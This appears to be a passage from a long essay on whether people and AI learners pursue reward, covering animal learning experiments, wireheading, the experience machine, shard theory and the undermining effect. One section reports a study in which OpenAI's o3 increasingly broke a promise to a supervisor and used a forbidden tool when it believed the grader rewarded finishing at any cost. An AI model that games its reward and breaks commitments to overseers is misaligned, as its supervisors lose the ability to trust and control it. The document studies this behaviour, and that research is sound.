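Silver and colleagues do not claim that people maximise income, which is the view these examples count against. A teenager may rob a shop because his friends will admire him tonight, and if his discount factor γ is low enough, his lifetime income hardly matters to him. Someone starting her first company can draw on what she learned from other long projects. But these replies add new rewards to the list, as Glukhov anticipates. If an innovator's reward includes a sense of calling, personal fulfilment and whatever else fits, nobody can tell what she is maximising.

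The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat made a similar complaint in 2021, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*. He calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also calls it circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. Roitblat compares this to the explanation given by a student in a Molière play, who says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

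The criticism is fair when applied to the definition, but not to the whole paper. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that trial-and-error learning would produce abilities such as language. This is not true by definition, because someone could build such a learner and find that it never acquires language. But the conjecture sets no time limit, so it is hard to refute in practice.

Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among actions an agent already produces. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. This limit was easy to miss in Skinner's experiments because pigeons peck at a lit disc in a dark box even without a reward. Roitblat is right, and the limit matters for people because many of their options come from imitation, instruction and reasoning. For example, an explanation of why someone became a nurse has to include how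 she came to consider nursing.

### What stimulus-response theorists deny

A stimulus-response theorist holds that an animal learns connections between situations and responses. Reward strengthens a connection, but the animal isn't guided by any idea of the reward when it acts. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a 2013 review by Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan, reports that these theorists liked to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. They accepted that there are processes inside the animal. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how Clark Hull calculated behaviour from unobserved quantities such as habit strength and drive. On his theory, a hungry rat runs through a maze faster than a full one, but it doesn't need to picture the food at the end.

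Experimenters can test this. If it is true, a rat that finds no reward in a maze should learn nothing useful about the way through. And if food becomes disgusting while a rat is away from the lever that delivers it, the rat should press the lever as before when it returns, until a press delivers the disgusting food.

Model-free learning comes close to the stimulus-response account. A model-free rat stores an estimate of the value of pressing the lever. The estimate is more than a bare link between stimulus and response, but it does not record that the reward was a sugar pellet. If the pellets change, the rat has to relearn the estimate through experience, which is why Kool (2018) calls the strategy habitual. A model-based rat stores what pressing the lever leads to and, separately, how good that outcome is.

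### Rats that learned without reward

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Some rats always found food at the end and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Others never found any and improved only a little. The remaining rats first found food on day 11, and by the next day they were making about as few wrong turns as the rats that had always found it. Ormrod (2008) notes that such results cast doubt on the law of effect, since these rats must have been learning the maze before they got any food. Tolman called this latent learning.

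The model-free forager that learned its way to the fruit tree could not have done this. After ten days without food, all its estimates would still be zero. From day 11 they would rise at only one more choice point per run, so the increases would take two weeks to reach the entrance. A learner that credited every choice on a rewarded run would be faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns it had taken.

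Stimulus-response theorists replied that leaving the maze may have been a mild reward, since the unfed rats did improve a little. This reward could have built up weak habits, which the food then energised. Hull later added an incentive term that works this way. The maze result is therefore better evidence against simple versions of the theory than against all of them.

Another of Tolman's findings has held up less well. In 1946, he and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by an indirect route, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. The rats tended to choose the path that led directly towards the food, as if they had a map in their heads. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) pools attempts to repeat the experiment and finds that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence that rats take shortcuts. Latent learning does not require such a map, because a rat can plan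 a route knowing only which turn leads to which corridor.

### Rats that stopped wanting the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a cleaner test in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then withdrew the lever and gave the rats pellets for nothing. Afterwards they injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third of these sessions, the injected rats refused the pellets altogether. The next day, the experimenters put the lever back but disconnected the pellet dispenser, so that no rat could find out by pressing that the pellets were now bad. The three kinds of learner should behave as follows:

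| Learner | What it has stored | At the start of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response | A strong connection between the lever and pressing | Presses |
| Model-free | "Pressing is worth 10" | Presses |
| Model-based | "Pressing gives a pellet" and "a pellet is now worth −5" | Holds back |

The injected rats pressed significantly less than the others from the start. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. The rats in the previous section showed the same ability when an outcome became more appealing instead of less. Once they craved salt, they rushed to the salt lever they had hated.

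In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla ruled out the possibility that the sick rats had merely come to dislike the box. They taught rats two actions, each of which earned a different food, and then made one food unpleasant. In the same box, the rats did less of the action that had earned that food and kept up the other.

All three learners in the table received the same rewards, yet they behave differently. This is a problem for Skinner's view that an animal's history explains its behavior. He could attribute the difference to genes, since he included genetic history, but a psychologist would still have to find out what kind of learner the genes had produced.

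With enough practice, a rat can go from acting for a reward to acting out of habit. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets in training stopped pressing a lever once the pellets were spoiled, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. People can form similar habits. In 2011, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn, and those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale kind as the fresh, although they disliked it. Habits are harder to produce in people in the laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found in 2009 that people who had pressed a button for a snack over three days kept pressing after they had eaten their fill of it, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training had no such effect.

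Even when people act from habit, the habit may not have formed through reward. Collingwood (2025) points out that experimenters define habits as responses that form through regular repetition, regardless of outcome, while most computer models of habit are model-free learners that depend on reward. Greenstreet found that mice learn to repeat frequent movements whether or not a reward follows, which supports the experimenters' definition and Watson's old idea about frequency. If this is right, reward explains habit, the most mechanical part of human behaviour, less well than it explains the rest.

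### A test of planning in people

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published an experiment designed to show both kinds of learning in one person. Seventeen people each made about 200 pairs of choices. They first chose between two symbols. The left symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and the right symbol did the opposite. On that screen they chose again between two symbols, each of which paid money with a probability that changed slowly.

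The revealing cases are those in which the first choice led to the less likely screen. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because left came before a win. A planner who now thinks blue pays 70% of the time and pink 40% would work out:

left: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

right: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61

She therefore switches to right, which is the better way to get back to blue. The full set of predictions is:

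| Last round | Model-free learner's next first choice | Planner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Likely screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Likely screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unlikely screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Unlikely screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Only the first choice can distinguish the two learners, because on the second screen both estimate the immediate payoff, as Kool (2017) explains in a formal model of such a task. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected a mixture of the two. People tended to repeat a first choice that had come before a win, but much less so when the win had come by the unlikely route. Brain scans also showed that the prediction-error signal in the striatum reflected planning as well as stored estimates, so even this signal does not belong to a purely habitual system.

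Later researchers have questioned this mixture. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received clearer instructions made almost entirely model-based choices. They argued that some of what looked like habit in earlier studies was planning based on a misunderstanding of the task. Wouter Kool and colleagues showed in 2016 that planning earned hardly any extra money in the original version of the task, so people had little reason to plan.

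Thomas Akam and colleagues warned in 2015 that a model-free learner with a good memory can imitate a planner. It could learn the habit "after a win on blue, choose right" without representing where choosing right leads. This worry is serious for animals that have practised such a task for months, but less so for people who have read the instructions and make a couple of hundred choices. Neither dispute supports the plain stimulus-response account, which cannot explain why the route to a win made any difference.

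Reward can also train a learner to plan. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a neural network on many short decision problems, including Daw's. After they stopped the training, the network's choices followed the planner's pattern, though it might have acquired one of Akam's clever habits. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found stronger evidence of planning in a network that had learned a box-pushing puzzle, also by a model-free method. The network represented where it was going to push the boxes, and when the researchers altered these representations, it carried out the altered plan.

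These results weaken another of Glukhov's arguments. He counts most impressive reinforcement learning programs as reflexive, and sees only a difference of degree between AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and a set of matchboxes that learns a tiny board game by adjusting the odds of each move. But AlphaZero, as Roitblat points out, uses the rules of the game to search through possible continuations before it moves, and the matchboxes do not. That makes AlphaZero closer to the architect in an old remark Glukhov cites, that the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the cell in his mind first.

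### Chomsky's dilemma

The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a different objection in his 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, and showing that people plan does not answer it. In a laboratory, a stimulus might be a lit disc and a reinforcement a food pellet. Chomsky argued that "stimulus" and "reinforcement" cover very little human speech in this strict sense, and explain nothing if they are stretched to mean whatever would account for the speech.

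Skinner suggested that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some subtle property of it. In TechTalks's retelling of the example, the person might instead have said "crooked" or "hideous", or proposed lunch. The psychologist can tell which property controlled the response only by hearing the remark. Chomsky found Skinner's use of "reinforcement" just as loose, because a reinforcing event did not have to reach the person or even happen, as long as the person imagined or hoped for it. Saying that the thought of future listeners reinforces a composer then means only that she wants people to hear her music. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* sums up Skinner's definition of reinforcement as "whatever has an effect" and calls it unsatisfactory for most people.

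The same choice arises over what "reward" means in the reward model. If it means food, warmth, sex and freedom from pain, then hunger strikers are a counterexample to the model. If it means whatever a person is trying to achieve, as in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's example of an athlete, then no behaviour could count against the model.

Specific accounts of learning from reward can certainly be false. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined recordings of parents talking with young children. The parents approved or disapproved mostly according to whether a remark was true, and seldom according to whether it was grammatical. Children nonetheless learn to speak grammatically, which they should not have done if approval taught grammar. Language models show that a general learner can pick up grammar from text, which counts against some of Chomsky's views, but they do not support the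 claim that approval teaches grammar. They learn mainly by predicting the next word, and the text supplies the right answer each time, so this is not trial-and-error learning from reward.

To answer the charge that reward explanations are empty, a defender has to identify rewards before seeing the behaviour they are supposed to explain, so that the predictions can turn out false. The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a way to do this in 1950. If chocolate makes a child press a lever more often, a researcher can test whether it also makes her tidy her blocks more often. David Premack refined the idea by measuring how much time animals spend on each activity when they are free to choose. He predicted that the preferred activity would reinforce the other one. In 1962 he reported that thirsty rats ran in order to drink, while rats that had plenty of water but had been unable to run drank in order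 to run.

Brain recordings provide another independent measure. Steinberg and colleagues, for instance, produced the dopamine signal themselves, so they did not have to infer it from what the rats learned. A measurable signal also means the model can be refuted. If someone came to value keeping promises although no teaching signal had ever accompanied keeping them, a defender who relies on such signals would have to admit that the person had learned this value some other way. But nobody has run this test for promises or honesty, so the defence is much better supported for juice than for the values critics care most about.

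Skinner's supporters think Chomsky criticised a theory Skinner did not hold. Kenneth MacCorquodale replied in 1970 that an operant is not a reflex set off by a single stimulus. Many features of a situation can influence it at once, and each word a speaker says can help prompt the next, so old habits can combine into a sentence nobody has rewarded. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that introductory textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourist positions. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that even Tolman was continuing an argument among behaviourists. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) likewise calls it anachronistic to read Tolman's early work as modern cognitive psychology, though some of his own wording lends itself to that reading.

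This is a good defence against the caricature, because it shows that a behaviourist theory can include goals. But the stimulus-response account still doesn't explain why Adams and Dickinson's rats held back from the lever. A chain of habits could produce that behaviour only if one of its links functioned as a thought about the pellet, and a behaviourist who adds such a link has accepted that the rat represents the outcome.

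### Which versions of the reward model are vulnerable

The stimulus-response objection succeeds against the view that model-free learning produces all human behaviour, but few AI researchers hold that view. Karpathy limits reinforcement learning in animals to things like motor skills, where habits are common anyway. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow their agents to plan with models. Byrnes gives planning to the learning subsystem and lets the steering subsystem reward or discourage thoughts as they arise. This partly resembles Skinner's view that thoughts are behaviour inside the skin, shaped by reinforcement like any other behaviour, but in Byrnes's account the thoughts can be about outcomes.

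The descriptive claim is not about how the brain works, so the evidence about habits does not count against it. A stronger objection is that the claim is empty, which its defenders can answer only by keeping to Bowling and colleagues' conditions without redescribing the outcomes. The evolution claim has content when it is about a particular inborn reward, such as sweetness, but much less when someone observes that people value something and then assumes they have an inborn drive for it.

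Evidence that an agent plans does not show what it ultimately wants. Adams and Dickinson's rats may have wanted the pellets themselves, or only the reward that pellets used to bring. Lithium chloride made the pellets unappealing and also removed the reward from eating them, so the rats would have left the lever alone in either case.

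## Whether people want reward itself

Adams and Dickinson's rats may have wanted pellets or only the reward that pellets brought. Telling these apart requires offering one without the other. Philosophers did this in thought experiments long before anyone could do it by stimulating the brain with an electrode. They usually took the reward to be felt pleasure, whereas AI researchers usually take it to be the brain's teaching signal, and evidence about one is not always evidence about the other.

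### Butler's argument about pleasure

In a book of sermons published in 1726, the English clergyman and philosopher Joseph Butler attacked the view that people pursue only their own pleasure. He argued that eating pleases a hungry person, and swallowing a stone does not, because she has an appetite for food and none for stones. The appetite must therefore exist before the pleasure, and it is for food rather than for pleasure.

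Butler's argument has two gaps. Some pleasures, such as a newborn's first taste of sugar, need no earlier desire. The philosopher Elliott Sober also pointed out in 1992 that a person might want food because she wants pleasure and believes food will provide it. She would then have an appetite for food before she enjoyed any, as Butler says, but only because she wanted pleasure.

Butler's argument works better for attachments that people acquire. Sripada's football fan is delighted when the Detroit Lions win only because he already cares whether they win. Someone who didn't care about the team and watched just to get that delight would be bored. Butler concluded that a person who desired nothing except her own happiness would have nothing to be happy about.

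The reward model changes the order of events by putting an inborn reward first. Learning then produces a desire, and the desire makes new pleasures possible. This would explain how pleasure could give rise to a desire for something else. But learning might produce only better ways of getting pleasure, and Butler's argument cannot rule that out.

### Rats and people with electrodes

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave rats an hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they began to starve. AI researchers call this behaviour wireheading: triggering the reward signal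 directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track.

It is harder to say what the rats wanted, since a rat does not know that it has a wire in its head. If the current acts as a strong teaching signal, even a model-free learner with no aims would press the lever more and more. Stimulation also does not always crowd out everything else. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported in 1964 that rats with constant access to the lever for weeks still ate enough to keep up their weight.

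People with electrodes in their brains can describe what stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans whose experiments on patients are now notorious, described in 1963 two men who could press buttons to stimulate different parts of their own brains. The first, who had narcolepsy, favoured a button that felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came. The second, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. He said he kept pressing it because it almost brought back a memory he was trying to recall. People may therefore press a button often without getting much pleasure from it, which fits the view that wanting and liking are separate.

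In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported on a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a region deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The current also gave her erotic sensations. She spent whole days stimulating herself, neglected her family, and got a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Her case shows that direct stimulation can take over a person's behaviour, but not that the signal was what she had wanted from her family all along. If it had been, she would have had little reason to ask them for help.

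Drug use offers a similar test on a much larger scale. In a survey of Americans published in 1994, James Anthony and colleagues found that dependence had developed in about 17% of people who had ever used cocaine and about 23% of those who had ever used heroin. If people wanted the largest immediate reward signal above all else, these figures should be far higher. However, someone who gives up cocaine may expect more long-term reward from her job and marriage, so the figures do not refute the view that people seek reward over a lifetime.

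### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) removes this complication. He imagines a machine that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, giving her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. She can choose her experiences in advance, and once inside she will believe they are real. Everyone else can plug in too, so she need not worry about abandoning anyone. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

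Felipe De Brigard suspected that many people refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. In a study published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. He told some students nothing about their real lives, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and some that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco.

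Dan Weijers (2014) tested Nozick's original question and a version meant to remove attachment to the status quo. In the new version, a stranger has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. Participants had to say which life would be best for him from now on.

| Study and question | Chose the machine | Chose reality |
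|---|---|---|
| Weijers: would you enter? | 16% | 84% |
| De Brigard: would you leave, knowing nothing about your real life? | 46% | 54% |
| De Brigard: would you leave for prison? | 87% | 13% |
| De Brigard: would you leave to be a rich artist? | 50% | 50% |
| Weijers: what is best for the stranger? | 55% | 45% |

Support for reality falls from 84% in Weijers's first question to 45% in his second, so attachment to the status quo might explain almost half of the refusals. This estimate is rough because the second question is also about somebody else, and about what is good for him rather than what anyone would choose. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people would enter the machine but 53% would take a pill with similar effects, which suggests that some people refuse simply because they dislike the thought of the tank.

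Even so, status quo bias cannot explain everything. More than half of De Brigard's students would have left the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Some may have hoped that the new life would be more pleasant, but that hope does not as easily explain why 45% chose real life for Weijers's stranger, since it was the less enjoyable option. The experiments therefore refute both the view that people want only pleasure and the view that reality always matters more to them than pleasure. Real decisions are mixed too. People with a parent who has Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, can take a test that shows whether they will develop it, but in most countries with figures, no more than about a quarter take it.

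A defender of the pleasure theory can say that people who refuse the machine are still following their feelings, because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant now. But that leaves Butler's question of why the thought is unpleasant. Most likely, they already care about things the machine would not give them, such as actually having a friend.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner explains how reward could lead people to care about things other than reward. Suppose a woman goes out for pizza with friends. She thinks it will be fun to see them, the pizza shop is nearby, and she should take a bite. The taste triggers reward. Her brain then works out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations, a process called credit assignment. None of those thoughts was about reward, so the meal doesn't strengthen a desire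 for reward. If she had been thinking about how strongly pizza would activate her reward circuits, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought instead. Turner accepts that a person could come to care about reward in this way, but he doesn't expect it to become her main motive.

He then considers a robot that is rewarded for picking up trash by a trainer who presses a button. The robot discovers the button and works out that pressing it would reinforce pressing it. It must decide whether to press using the motives it already has, which concern trash. Pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor, so it has a reason not to start. Turner thinks people usually decline to wirehead for the same reason. For example, a woman who loves her dog can foresee that a life of brain stimulation would leave the dog unfed.

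One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so should produce agents that want it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours robots that seek reward, robots that seek the goal and robots that seek red things.

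Another objection appeals to theorems guaranteeing that certain learning methods will eventually find the most rewarding policy. Value iteration, for example, passes the estimated value of a distant reward back step by step, as happened on the forager's walks to the fruit tree. If cocaine is extremely rewarding, a learner using this method will eventually travel across the world to get it. But the guarantee requires a learner that has taken everything into account, including what it would be like to take the drug, and people can avoid finding out. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has decided never to smoke because he does not want to become addicted.

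Turner's argument shows that an agent can learn from reward without coming to aim at it. It does not show that people never aim at it, and one of his footnotes suggests that they do. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose, for instance, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. In the footnote, he grants that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure counts as reward, which he doubts is quite right, most people are reward optimisers about pizza. But few dog owners would choose to feel certain that their dog was well while it starved, so the same person may want reward itself in some cases and not in others.

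### Values as habits tied to situations

Turner and Pope built on this argument in their 2022 essay "The shard theory of human values". A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have built up and certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a friendship shard.

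Turner and Pope use the theory to explain why people's concern for others is uneven. Many people would jump into a pond to save a drowning child but give little money to save children far away. Philosophers often call this inconsistent. According to shard theory, seeing a child in danger activates a value that reading a charity's statistics does not, because the value formed in situations more like seeing the child. This is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that people would be ashamed to be seen walking past the pond. Unless researchers can identify shards independently, shard theory risks explaining too much, like an explanation that adds a new reward for every new behaviour.

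In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a small neural network that had been trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found the parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and by changing them they could partly control where it went. The network had learned several aims that depended on the situation, and none of them was reward. Nobody has found anything comparable for friendship in a human brain.

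Byrnes gives a reason to think human values depend on reward for longer than this picture suggests. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says he thinks people usually go on learning and gradually settle into whatever suits their inborn reward function, rather than keeping the patterns of thought and behaviour they learned as children. He points to heritability studies, which find that the effects of parenting style fade once children grow up, and to how quickly American adults changed their minds about gay marriage. He allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

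The heritability evidence supports Byrnes's view only indirectly, because genes also affect people's looks, health and abilities, which change how their lives turn out. But continued learning is hard to deny. Byrnes notes that depressed people may start to find things they used to enjoy unpleasant, and then stop wanting to do them. If a friendship stopped being rewarding for years, a friendship shard would presumably weaken too.

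This also limits Turner's explanation of why people refuse to wirehead, which assumes that they protect their present values. Byrnes thinks people have a strong but not universal tendency to do so. A man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is. But people often welcome changes in what they want and call it getting wiser. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes writes that he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children.

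The reward-function model doesn't require people to aim at reward. Over ten years, a woman may give up parties for gardening because gardening is more rewarding, without ever asking herself which is more rewarding. Her reward function has changed what she wants without giving her a desire for reward itself.

### How a learner could come to pursue reward

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his argument to a family of model-free methods, so as it stands it does not cover people, who also plan. Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for agents that plan. Such an agent judges its plans with a learned value function, which attaches desirability to concepts in its picture of the world, such as sweets or friends. Once the agent knows about its own reward signal, desirability could become attached to that too. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward other things being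 equal, from a strong one, caring about nothing else. He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one, though he doubts that wanting to feel good is quite the same as wanting the reward signal.

One of his reasons comes from the blocking effect, in which rats learn nothing about a sound if a light already predicts the food. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 10. Years later she reads that sweets also cause certain signals in her brain. The next time she eats one, she gets the reward she expected, so the prediction error is 10 − 10 = 0 and the thought of the brain signals gains no appeal. If this is right, knowing how reward works is not enough to make someone want it. The prediction follows from a well-tested effect, but nobody has tested it on desires like these.

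Even a model-free method can produce an agent that keeps track of reward. In the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives an example with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to choose the left lever and keeps choosing it after the reward moves to the right. A second network has a memory of past rewards and is trained by the same method while the reward moves back and forth. After a switch, it picks the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes, with no further training. It learned to follow the reward because neither lever was rewarded throughout its training.

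Many of today's AI systems train on a wide range of tasks, and one experiment suggests that this can have a similar effect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the automated grader, which scores answers during training, rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Other copies learned the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that would let it finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Later versions also sided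 more with the grader in conflicts over coding style, while their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The study does not show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, but it is good evidence that more training on reward can make a system's behaviour depend more on what it thinks will be rewarded.

This result does not transfer directly to people. A grader is an outside judge whose standards a model can read about, so its nearest human equivalent is an examiner or a boss. Students do learn to write what the examiner likes, but an examiner's mark is not the reward signal in a student's brain, and nobody can look up what will produce that signal. A language model has also read about graders before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a child has had years of rewards from food and company before she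 has any concept of a reward signal. The child's rewards keep coming from the same few people, so she can become attached to them, while the model's tasks keep changing and a grader is one of the few things they have in common.

### Whether people seek reward badly

Seth Herd, who has a background in cognitive neuroscience, argues in the same forum discussion that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. He thinks they estimate the future reward of a choice by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how good each one seems. For example, someone considering the experience machine pictures her family's grief, and this one image outweighs thousands of pleasant days. Herd expects that more rational people would pursue reward more accurately. Another participant replied that some very rational people turn down reward when it conflicts with what they care about.

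Herd's explanation fits many ordinary mistakes, such as buying a boat and hardly using it. To see whether it also fits cases like the machine, suppose a woman's child is missing. She can search, or she can take a pill that will make her certain for the rest of her life that the child is safe. With invented numbers:

| Option | How good it seems to her now | Reward she would go on to receive |
|---|---|---|
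| Search for the child | 20 | 5 |
| Take the pill | −50 | 30 |

If Herd is right, the middle column is the mother's mistaken forecast of the last one. Correcting the forecast should change her decision, just as an investor who wants a profit will sell her shares once she learns they are about to fall. But a mother who understood exactly how good the pill would make her feel would still search. Her brain may have learned the numbers in the middle column from past rewards, but she is not using them to predict her future reward.

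A defender can reply that people often fail to correct feelings they know to be wrong. Someone with a phobia of flying may accept that the plane is safe and still refuse to board. Byrnes's account of the brain allows for this. In his view, whether Carol takes cocaine depends on whether she finds the thought of taking it appealing at that moment, which is a different question from whether it would bring her reward or whether she expects it to. The mother and the person with the phobia could both be acting on the immediate appeal of a thought. But the person with the phobia would usually be glad to lose the fear, while the mother doesn't regard her concern for the child as a mistake.

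## What payment and curiosity show about motivation

Children draw, adults do crosswords and monkeys take apart mechanical puzzles without any payment or prize. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake. It can be used to test a simple version of the reward model, in which different rewards for the same activity add up.

Suppose solving a puzzle is worth 3 to a student because she enjoys it, and an experimenter adds a payment worth 7. If she learns from prediction errors, her estimate of the puzzle's value rises towards 10. When the payments stop, the next puzzle produces an error of 3 − 10 = −7, and her estimate gradually falls back to 3. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019), behaviourists around 1970 also expected people to return to their old level of activity. But several experiments found that people ended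 up below that level, which psychologists call the undermining effect.

### Puzzles, drawings and late parents

Edward Deci reported the first such experiments on people in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In one, 24 students worked on a puzzle called Soma, fitting blocks together to match pictures, in three sessions on different days. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each solution. In the middle of each session, the experimenter told the students to do whatever they liked, left the room for eight minutes, and secretly timed how long they kept working on the puzzles when they could have read magazines instead. The paid students spent much less time on the puzzles in the third session's break than in the first, a drop that the unpaid students did not match.

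Deci also compared two teams of four headline writers at a student newspaper. One team earned 50 cents per headline for three weeks. After the payments ended, the team that had not been paid kept getting faster, while the other hardly improved. In a third experiment, he praised students instead of paying them, and they stayed interested in the puzzles. Ryan and colleagues defend Deci's conclusions but admit that his samples were too small, that the first result was only marginally significant, and that a leading journal would probably reject the paper today.

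Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a better experiment in 1973. They chose 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put the pens out again during free play and watched what the children did.

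| Group | Share of free play spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised a certificate and received it | 8.6% |
| Received a certificate as a surprise | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

The certificate itself cannot explain the drop, because the children who got it as a surprise drew as much as those who got nothing. The drop came from having drawn in order to get the certificate. A learner that only repeats whatever came before a reward should not draw less in the first group than in the third.

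In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied the effect of a punishment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week 5, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for parents who picked up their children more than ten minutes late. They abolished it at the start of week 17. The figures below are average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week.

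| Centres | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The best-known explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service. Parents had felt they should not take advantage of a patient teacher, and now they felt entitled to buy her time. The 10-shekel fine was also cheap compared with a babysitter, who charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. This does not explain why lateness stayed high after week 16, so Gneezy and Rustichini add another social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

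Their other explanation does not involve norms. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they were late too often. Suppose a father gains 20 shekels' worth of convenience from being late, and believes that each late pick-up carries a 2% chance of the centre expelling his child, a loss he values at 2,000 shekels. His expected loss is 40, so he comes on time. When the centre introduces the fine, he infers that it is lenient and will not expel his child, so being late now gains him 20 − 10 = 10. When the centre drops the fine, being late gains him the full 20. He has maximised his own advantage throughout, and his behaviour matches the table. Gneezy and Rustichini say that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

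A French town had the opposite experience. Deschamps and Pénin's *La construction d'une sanction* (2014) reports that Asnières-sur-Seine began charging late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, and that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. It also made the charge rise with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept the power to exclude children as a last resort. Because the town did all this at once, nobody can tell which part worked, but the self-interested father in Haifa had stopped worrying about one part, the threat of exclusion.

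In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people in an online survey. Fines reduced how much lateness respondents expected of themselves, and moral attitudes did not shift as the favour-to-service explanation requires. People may be poor judges of what they would do in the real situation. Even so, the day-care study is the weakest of the famous cases against the reward model, because a reward maximiser with incomplete information could have produced the same result.

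### How often rewards backfire

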